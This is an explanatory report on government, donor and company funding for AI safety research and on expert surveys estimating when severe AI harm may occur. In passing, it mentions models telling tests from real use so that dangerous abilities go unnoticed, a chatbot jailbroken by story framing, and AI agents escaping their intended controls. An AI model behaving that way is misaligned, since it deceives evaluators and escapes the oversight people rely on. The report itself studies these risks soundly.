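# Public Funding for AI Safety Research and Expert Timelines for Severe AI Risks

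## What counts as public funding for AI safety research, and what is a risk timeline?

Public funding for AI safety research is money that governments and intergovernmental bodies put into technical and scientific work meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Companies and private donors pay for most of this work, and governments pay for a small part. In the UK, the main public body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems available) and funds outside researchers. The United States has a counterpart inside its Commerce Department. Governments disagree about how much to spend and on what, partly because they disagree about when severe harm might occur. A minister who expects it within five years has reason to fund different research from one who expects it in forty years, or never.

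Severe harm here means any large-scale damage from AI, such as an engineered epidemic or a long power grid failure. Existential risk is a narrower and worse category that covers only human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Thresholds differ between surveys, so two forecasts of "catastrophe" may concern quite different events.

### What the researchers do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems use their abilities as people intend. One common method asks people to compare a model's answers, then trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a proposal in which the model defends its answer in a debate, often against a copy of itself, and a human who could not have checked the answer alone judges who won. Researchers can test such a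 method on a subject that the model knows better than its supervisor but less well than an expert. In medicine, for example, a layperson would supervise the model and a doctor would mark the result.

Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. For example, if a bank's model turns down loan applicants, researchers may not be able to tell from its decisions alone whether it inferred an applicant's race from the address and acted on it, so they study the calculations that produced those decisions.

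A robust system behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under attack. A chatbot may refuse a direct request for a nerve-agent recipe but comply when the user asks for it as part of a story. Robustness researchers look for such wordings and train the model to refuse them too.

Evaluation measures what a system can do and how it tends to behave. In an uplift study, for example, one group of novices attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet, and the difference between their results estimates what the model adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, warns that evaluation has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

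### Where the boundary runs

Few people would deny that these four kinds of work belong to the field, but they disagree about work on fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI is safety research, so work on biased hiring software or privacy counts as much as work on runaway systems. They find that many researchers use the term only for work on catastrophic harm from future systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to philosophical writing on superintelligence, which a 2016 paper turned into a list of five technical problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the field's boundary affects who gets funding and who gets heard, and that a narrow boundary can deprive useful work of support.

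This argument is strong as a case for how to organise a discipline, but weaker as a guide to accounting. Someone who agrees that research on bias prevents harm may still want to know how much a government spends on preventing severe harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition in the same way, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered.

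A second source of confusion is that definitions of safety and security conflict. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. Bengio and colleagues include malicious misuse under safety and use "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. A project to stop chatbots from coaching terrorists is therefore safety research only under Bengio and colleagues' definition.

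Cyber defence and biosecurity raise a larger difficulty, since much of that work uses AI to protect something else. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four items under the heading of AI security:

| Item | Announced |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| Additional money for AISI | £120 million |
| Centre using AI to find cyber weaknesses | £70 million |
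| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

The total is £415 million. AISI's share is 29 per cent, and it is the only item whose main purpose is to test and understand AI systems. Most of the rest pays for what Bengio and colleagues call defensive technologies, which reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. Better outbreak surveillance, for example, would be worth having even if language models did not exist. Such spending is useful, but it falls outside AI safety research under the definition at the start of this section. If it is included, it should have a separate line, because here it more than triples the figure.

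Some safety work also improves the product. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this problem safety-capability entanglement. Some safety measures may advance what AI systems can do, and some may need advanced systems to carry them out. For example, training a chatbot on human preferences can make it more likely to refuse to help a poisoner, but also better at following instructions, which is what customers pay for. A grant for such training therefore partly funds capability research, which is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. The usual test is the project's purpose, which is easy to pass because applicants state the purpose themselves.

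"Public good" in that title is an economics term for something that benefits people who did not pay for it and is not used up when one person uses it. The eradication of a disease is a standard example. A published method for detecting deceptive models is also a public good, unlike a fix that a company keeps for its own product.

### From promise to payment

A headline figure for public funding may refer to any of four stages. A minister *announces* a sum. A law *authorises* it, which only permits the government to provide it. The legislature *appropriates* it by voting it into a budget. The department *spends* it by paying it out.

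The US system clearly separates these stages. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains that an authorisation law does not fund a programme that depends on annual votes; a later appropriation act must do that. The appropriation lets an agency make binding commitments, such as contracts and grants, and the payments follow. The speed of payment varies by activity, according to *The Appropriations Process*, an overview from the Congressional Research Service. Money lapses if the agency does not commit it within the permitted period, typically one or several years.

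The American counterpart of AISI shows how far the figures can drift apart. As Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for fiscal 2026. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient", proposed $100 million a year, and withdrew the proposal. So an honest person could attach $10 million, $20 million, $100 million or, by adding up the six years, $120 million to the same office, and only the $10 million was money it could commit. (The office's name is no steadier. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and it appears to be the body that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super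 Intelligence.)

The authorisation stage is less distinct in Britain. According to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), a manual for officials, ministers may generally do whatever statute does not forbid, but they can finance their plans only if Parliament votes the money. Members of Parliament may propose to reduce a sum but not to increase it. A department loses the authority to use any money it has not used by the end of the financial year, on 31 March. Parliament holds its regular votes in early spring and in summer, so it would normally not vote on new money announced in October 2026 until 2027.

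Governments do not always provide the money they announce. In the year before the 2024 general election, UK ministers announced £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which funds computing power for AI. The next government shelved both. The responsible department said its predecessors had promised the money but never allocated it in the budget, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on housing for the supercomputer. The Conservatives replied that officials had been telling ministers to expect the department to underspend its budget for the year when the election was called. That November the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* reported.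 Another £300 million for the AI Research Resource survived because it was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

Support in kind from companies is not public money, even when it is announced alongside government funding. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the new lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which the government is providing £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. A credit lets the lab use the company's own service up to a stated price. The lab cannot use it to pay a virologist, buy a freezer or buy services from a rival supplier. The lab might not use all its credits, and their stated price may be well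 above what the service costs the company to provide.

Governments also provide support in kind. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, offers researchers and students shared computing and data. The public cost of this support is what the government spent to provide it. Adding the market value of the computing hours would count the same support twice.

### How to read a timeline

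In debates about AI, a timeline is a curve that gives the probability that some event will have happened by each future date. Because the probabilities are cumulative, the curve cannot fall from one date to a later one.

A hypothetical forecaster might put the chance of a certain disaster at 10 per cent within 5 years, 30 per cent within 10, and 50 per cent within 25. These figures are cumulative, so there is a 20 per cent chance that the disaster happens between the fifth and tenth years, and another 20 per cent chance that it happens in the following fifteen. The yearly risk is highest between the fifth and tenth years, when the cumulative probability rises by an average of four percentage points a year, compared with just over one point a year afterwards.

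The median of this curve is 25 years, because the forecaster gives the disaster a 50 per cent chance of happening by then. The other 50 per cent covers every later date and the possibility that the disaster never happens. Reading the median as "expected in 25 years" is a mistake, and reading it as "safe until then" is a worse one. If the curve rises evenly after year ten, a government that waited twenty years to prepare would face a chance of about 43 per cent that the disaster came first. Ten years without the disaster would not refute the forecast, since the forecaster gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance.

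The median also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A second forecaster might say 1 per cent within 5 years, 5 per cent within 10, and 50 per cent within 25. This forecaster has the same median as the first but puts the chance of disaster in the coming decade at a sixth of the first's estimate. For a budget that covers the next few years, the early part of the curve matters more than the midpoint.

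### Capability and harm

A capability timeline concerns when AI reaches a stated level of ability, such as matching people at almost all mental tasks. A harm timeline concerns when AI causes damage of a stated size. People often quote capability timelines as if they were harm timelines, but the two dates can be far apart. Bengio and colleagues point out that the social effect of a given level of capability depends on where people deploy the systems, how they use them, and how others respond.

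Harm can come later than the capability that makes it possible, or not at all. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models may already have that capability, but no attack using such help has killed a million people. Harm can also come before AI matches people at everything, since a system can be dangerous in one field without doing so.

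A harm timeline also differs mathematically from a timeline for a system's arrival, because the harm may never happen. Suppose a certain kind of system is sure to exist within ten years, and there is a one in five chance that it ever causes a disaster of a given size. The harm curve for that system can never rise above 20 per cent, so it has no median, however soon the system arrives. A harm timeline also depends on what people do in the meantime, including how much safety research they fund. Forecasters who expect governments to respond will give lower figures than those who assume present policy continues, even if they agree about the technology.

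Economists need a common measure to compare the size of a harm with a budget. One such measure is willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to remove a stated risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one expected life. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and US policy uses a figure of about $10 million.

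### Why money and dates belong to one argument

Research takes years, so its value depends on whether its results arrive before the harm does. The research lag is the time between paying for research and its results reducing risk. It starts when a department spends the money, which may be long after a minister announced it. If the lag is eight years, a grant paid today cannot help prevent a disaster in year five but may do a great deal to prevent one in year fifteen. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A government that waits cannot always make up the lost time by spending more at once, because a field has a limited absorptive capacity, which is the amount of extra money it can use before the return on it falls sharply.

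## How much is spent on AI safety research now, and who pays?

Published government budgets for AI safety research total between $130 million and $250 million a year, most of it from Britain. Donors give roughly as much. AI companies probably spend more than both, but the leading ones do not publish a figure. These totals are rough because they count money that was planned, approved or promised, and very few funders publish what they have actually paid out.

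### The British package of October 2026

John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced most of the package on 24 October 2026 and the rest in his Budget four days later. Press accounts of its size differ. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) put it at more than £600 million. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) added up the named items and got £621 million, a total the government had not given. After the Budget, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million. By then Healey had added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities. Those two items raise the EconoTimes total to £685 million. A study of AI's effect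 on jobs, at £10 million a year, may account for the rest.

AISI's £120 million is the part that clearly pays for AI safety research in the narrow sense. It makes up 19 per cent of the £621 million and about 17 per cent of the £700 million. The new agentic unit's £40 million is harder to classify, because watching for rogue agents in real use is closer to policing than to research, but developing the detection methods would count as research. If all £40 million counts, the narrow share rises to about 23 per cent of the £700 million.

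The narrow share excludes the biosecurity money because it pays for defensive technology. The Cabinet Office says the £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will start by detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccine and treatment development. The other £65 million pays for surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.

The total also excludes the £130 million for cyber defence, though that money may add to the demand for safety research. Part of it will pay for AI agents that protect critical infrastructure, and Stan points out that the Treasury did not say how far its new tools would act without human oversight. An agent with access to a power company's network needs to be tested for reliability.

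The remaining £206 million in EconoTimes' count mostly funds industrial policy. The Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, gets £60 million, half as much as AISI. Another £60 million goes to research and procurement, and smaller sums go to local partnerships, an institute for the economics of AI, a chip-design academy and a challenge prize.

### What AISI has to spend

The Treasury called the £120 million "additional", presumably to the research budgets that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published in October 2025. DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over the four years. It described this as enough to maintain current operations. The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9 per cent cut in cash terms, and inflation would make the real cut larger each year.

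The new money therefore increases the four-year plan by half, if ministers leave that plan unchanged. They said the economics institute would get its £23 million over three years, but gave no period for AISI's money. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. If AISI received it all in the first of those years, its budget would rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. A one-year increase would make it hard to hire permanent staff, but might suit a one-off purchase of computing power.

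Even the £60 million is only planned spending. DSIT warned that its figures "should be treated as a guide" because it might move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and give more to those that do well. AISI's £240 million is 0.4 per cent of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years, and the UK Space Agency gets nearly twelve times as much.

Some of AISI's money goes to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme with grants of up to £200,000. AISI's larger Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The public part of these funds presumably comes out of AISI's yearly budget, so adding it to the £60 million would count it twice. OpenAI's contribution is new money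 for the field, but it isn't public funding.

Another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backs risky projects in many sciences. In 2024 it launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. DSIT plans to give ARIA £1.22 billion over the four years to 2029/30, but most of that is not for AI safety.

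### The United States

The American figures are smaller and harder to interpret. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, quotes the instructions that accompanied NIST's appropriation for fiscal 2026. They set a minimum of $55 million for the wider programme of AI research and measurement science, but a maximum of $10 million for the Center, so the Center could receive less.

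NIST's own officials give a slightly different figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the Center's existing funding at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. In the same request, the administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft bill, so the $28.0 million counts here as announced.

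Much of the Center's work is not safety research. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the Center. Three concern the adoption of American AI at home, its adoption abroad, and competition with China. The other two, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries, are closer to safety. The 2027 request is similarly mixed. It would fund both tests of whether commercial models help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and the promotion of American technology over foreign rivals.

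It is also unclear who benefits from the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the Center in November 2026 as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. An unpublished test may still help the government or the company whose model was tested, but it does little for outside researchers who want to improve the method.

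Two larger agencies pay for some safety research, but their budgets do not show how much. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research in nearly every field. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, and the administration asked for about $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027. In 2023 the NSF awarded $10.9 million through a programme on safe learning systems, which it ran with support from a private donor. The military research agency DARPA has paid for work on making AI resistant to deception and attack. Neither agency organises its budget around AI safety, so an outsider would have to check each grant and decide whether to count it. Estimates of total spending are too low if they omit these agencies and far too high if they include all their AI research.

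Kovac (2026) reported in July, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, that the United States had pledged $5 billion to bring AI into scientific research. The pledge is 500 times the Center's appropriation and could easily distort the comparison with Britain, because it funds the use of AI as a research tool, much as the British biosecurity lab uses it. A better model of protein folding, for example, does not help anyone tell whether a chatbot is deceiving its users. The White House's science adviser also said that total federal research funding would decline in 2027 despite the pledge.

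### Other governments

Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute in the 2024 federal budget. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, set up in 2022 with S$50 million, as its national AI safety institute. The centre also works on privacy technology, so only part of that sum counts as AI safety funding. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The EU also funds relevant research through its general science programmes, but, as with the NSF, it is hard to classify which of that research counts as AI safety.

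Japan put its institute inside an existing public agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea put its institute inside an existing state electronics laboratory. Some of their spending on staff and buildings may therefore appear in the parent body's budget. China's counterpart is a network of universities and research institutes, so a separate figure is even harder to find. A missing figure doesn't mean a country spends nothing, because it can do a fair amount of safety research with people already on the public payroll. Britain accounts for a large share of the known total partly because it labels its spending clearly.

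### Donors

The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It has made a $160 million grant to the organisation Resolution, of which $52 million is conditional. The unconditional $108 million is more than ten times the annual appropriation for the American Center, and more than AISI's planned annual budget of about $80 million (converted at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which puts AISI's extra £120 million at $161 million). However, a grant can cover several years, so comparing all of it with a single year of public money can overstate the donor's relative spending.

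Coefficient Giving also funds many smaller projects. In early 2025, under its old name, it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed a much larger sum, $25 billion, to curing diseases and "AI resilience". Even 2 per cent of that would be $500 million, more than all the government programmes above spend in a year. But the foundation has not said how it will divide the money or over what period, so the commitment can't yet be counted as annual spending.

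### What the companies disclose

AI companies publish a good deal of safety research but disclose very little about its cost, and they can promise safety spending without giving outsiders any way to check it. The best-known commitment came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superhuman systems. In May 2024, after the team's leaders resigned, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

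Staff numbers offer a rough alternative. If the leading companies together employed 1,000 people on safety, and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, the total would be $1 billion. Both numbers are invented for illustration. With half as many people, the total would be $500 million. If the count included everyone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests, the total might double. A company could therefore honestly report very different figures for the same year, depending on whom it counts.

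### Adding it up

The table sets out the main sums. "Announced" covers plans and requests as well as ministers' promises.

| Payer and recipient | Amount | Period | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI, existing plan | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Announced | Testing of models, research and grants |
| UK: AISI, addition | £120 million | Not stated | Announced | Testing, research and technical standards |
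| UK: National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not stated | Announced | Detecting rogue AI agents and responding to incidents |
| UK: ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Announced | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | Testing, and promotion of American AI |
| US: NIST's AI research | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | Measurement and research, some of it on safety |
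| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Announced | Safety research |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Announced | Safety and privacy technology |
| European Commission | About €9 million | Tender of 2025 | Announced | Risk assessment of general-purpose models |
| Coefficient Giving: Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | Private grant, $52 million of it conditional | AI safety |
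| AI companies | Not disclosed | Every year | Private | In-house safety work |

Turning the government rows into a yearly total takes some guesswork. The low estimate is about $130 million. It includes $80 million a year for AISI's existing plan and $10 million for the American Center, with ARIA's programme spread over four years, the Canadian and Singaporean money over five, and the European tender over three. The high estimate is almost $250 million. It replaces the Center with all of NIST's $55 million for AI research and adds the two new British sums, spread over three years. Britain's share is between 70 and 80 per cent in both.

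Both estimates leave out the NSF, DARPA, Japan, South Korea, China and the EU's general science programmes, so the true figure for all governments is higher. Very little of the money in either estimate has a published record of payment, so the true figure could instead be lower.

Donors' yearly spending is harder to estimate. Adding Coefficient Giving's $40 million call for proposals to the firm part of the Resolution grant, spread over three years, gives about $75 million. Counting the whole Resolution grant in one year gives $200 million. Based on these figures, governments and donors together would spend between about $200 million and $450 million a year.

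### Compared with spending on capability

In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast that they would together spend about $650 billion on capital investment that year, largely on data centres and chips for AI. That is 1,400 to 3,250 times what governments and donors spend on AI safety. The comparison is unfair, though, because data centres mostly serve customers, and safety researchers use them too.

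Research budgets are a better comparison, though fewer are public. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that pace it would spend about $13 billion in a year, 30 to 67 times what governments and donors spend on safety. Some of OpenAI's spending goes to safety work, so this comparison is also imperfect.

The next table shows how much the ratio depends on the definitions. It reuses the invented $1 billion for safety work inside companies and adds another round number, $50 billion, for research and development at all the leading AI companies.

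| Safety spending | Capability spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and donors | Capital investment by four companies, $650 billion | 1 to 1,400 up to 1 to 3,250 |
| The same, plus $1 billion inside companies | Capital investment by four companies, $650 billion | 1 to 450 up to 1 to 540 |
| The same, plus $1 billion inside companies | Research and development, $50 billion | 1 to 34 up to 1 to 42 |

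A defensible range for the ratio is therefore about 1:40 to 1:3,000. The first figure depends on guesses about what companies do in private. The second leaves out their safety work and counts spending on buildings and chips as research. Anyone who quotes a single ratio should state what spending is included on each side.

Older estimates disagree for the same reasons, and also because they count different things. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, compared with billions on making AI more capable. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted publications and found that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of AI research. Both could be right, because safety's share looks larger when measured in papers than in dollars. A paper on interpretability counts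 as much as a paper on a new training method, even if the second cost a hundred times more to produce, and a company that trains a model in secret may publish no paper.

The 2020 figure is now a poor guide to total spending in the field, since AISI's planned budget alone exceeds it. The ratio of safety to capability spending may not have improved, because capability spending has also grown enormously. A better ratio also wouldn't necessarily mean more safety research. If the four companies cancelled half their data centres, the ratio in the first row of the table would double without anyone hiring another safety researcher.

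## When do experts expect severe harm from AI?

In mid-2026 a panel of AI experts estimated a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Their other answers imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. They put the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at between 1 and 5 per cent, depending on how fast AI improves. Other groups of experts gave higher figures, but mostly for different events. In most surveys, experts estimate how likely harm is by some deadline, or when AI will reach a certain level of ability, rather than when harm will come.

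### Catastrophe within five years

The shortest deadline in the main surveys is five years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI would cause between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, with optional written reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons, and could change their own ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repetition helps to separate real disagreement from different understandings of a definition.

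To qualify for the panel, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Nearly half worked at universities and 4 per cent at frontier AI companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists staff of the British and South Korean safety institutes as panel members, so some of the experts worked for bodies that receive public funding for AI safety.

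The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" saw a 15 per cent chance that the risk would cause catastrophic harm within the five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, has published the question the experts answered.

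In this study, "substantial" harm includes up to 99 deaths, and "severe" harm up to a million. Harm is "catastrophic" if it kills more than a million people or, even without any deaths, costs more than $100 billion or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy or a total loss of privacy. At the US figure of about $10 million for a statistical life, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths.

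The main results are also for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI. In that scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95 per cent interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
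|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and includes harm from accidents and from systems with the wrong goals. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems, and MIT Sloan describes it as a condition that can make other risks worse.

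Adding up the percentages does not give the total chance of a catastrophe, because the categories overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, the total might be little more than 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the total, and they warn against inferring a high one from the 18 figures.

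The figures are averages, and the intervals show how much each average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. Individual opinions varied much more widely than these intervals, and the experts disagreed most about how many points to put on the catastrophic level. When all 272 chose the three risks that worried them most, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

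The last column of the table gives the experts' estimates assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by nearly half for dangerous capabilities and by more than half for competitive dynamics. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, it fell by eight percentage points to 9 per cent. The estimates stayed at 12 per cent for environmental harm and 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5 per cent.

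That comparison is directly relevant to public spending because it is a rare estimate of how much difference action would make, but it doesn't include what the action would cost. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers. So one expert may have pictured a few more safety grants, while another pictured a licensing system for AI companies.

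### Smaller disasters and larger ones

The 62 per cent figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, people whose predictions were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey, or "wave", which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

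The median superforecaster, at 70 per cent, was more pessimistic than the median expert, while the public, at 35 per cent, was much less pessimistic. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold that one airliner crash could meet if AI caused it. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths correspond to $500 million, so this threshold is much easier to meet than the $100 billion alternative. In the Delphi study, the dollar threshold was the easier one to meet. Because "$100 billion" appears in both surveys, readers could easily think they are about the same thing.

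The institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming that it would. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the chance that the event happens at all gives its overall probability by each date, but only approximately, since the calculation combines the medians of two questions.

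| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | About 16% | About 18% |
| 2035 | 31% | 35% |
| 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The median year is 2035 only if we assume that the event happens. Without that assumption, the experts' curve reaches 50 per cent around 2045 if it rises evenly after 2035. The yearly risk is highest between 2032 and 2035, at nearly four percentage points, and falls to about two points afterwards. Half of the risk up to 2050 comes before the end of 2035. If research takes eight years to produce results, a grant paid in 2027 would come too late to reduce that half.

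These figures are lower than the Delphi results would suggest. The LEAP experts gave about a 16 per cent chance of an event killing at least 50 people by the end of 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance, a year earlier, of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may arise because only the Delphi study counted intangible harm. The Delphi experts also had to assume that governments would do nothing new, whereas the LEAP panel could allow for a response. The median LEAP expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The Delphi figures are also means, which a minority of very high estimates can pull well above the typical answer.

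LEAP's larger threshold is a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The institute asked how likely AI would be to cause one in each of two hypothetical scenarios. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median expert answered as follows:

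| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the table, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve over the period to 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because fast progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective laws. The table gives no overall estimate, but readers can calculate one by assigning a probability to each scenario. If the two are equally likely and nothing in between is possible, the risk is 3 per cent by 2050 and 6 per cent by 2100.

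The experts also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause, including war and natural pandemics. In the rapid world they put it at 15 per cent by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow world AI's share was about 30 per cent.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used the same threshold and dates. Its AI experts gave a median of 0.35 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 12 per cent by 2100, close to what LEAP's experts later gave for the rapid world. The tournament's superforecasters were far less worried, giving 0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 per cent. Four years later, however, LEAP's superforecasters were slightly more worried than its experts about the smaller event.

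Some of the damage LEAP asked about would build up gradually. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online crime in 2025, according to FBI figures. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. If AI improves rapidly, experts also saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Neither kind of harm would necessarily count as a major "event", but both could count towards the Delphi study's idea of catastrophe. Even if AI improves slowly, reported online crime in the United States alone would cost more than $100 billion over five years, though much of that loss would happen without AI.

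### When AI might match professionals

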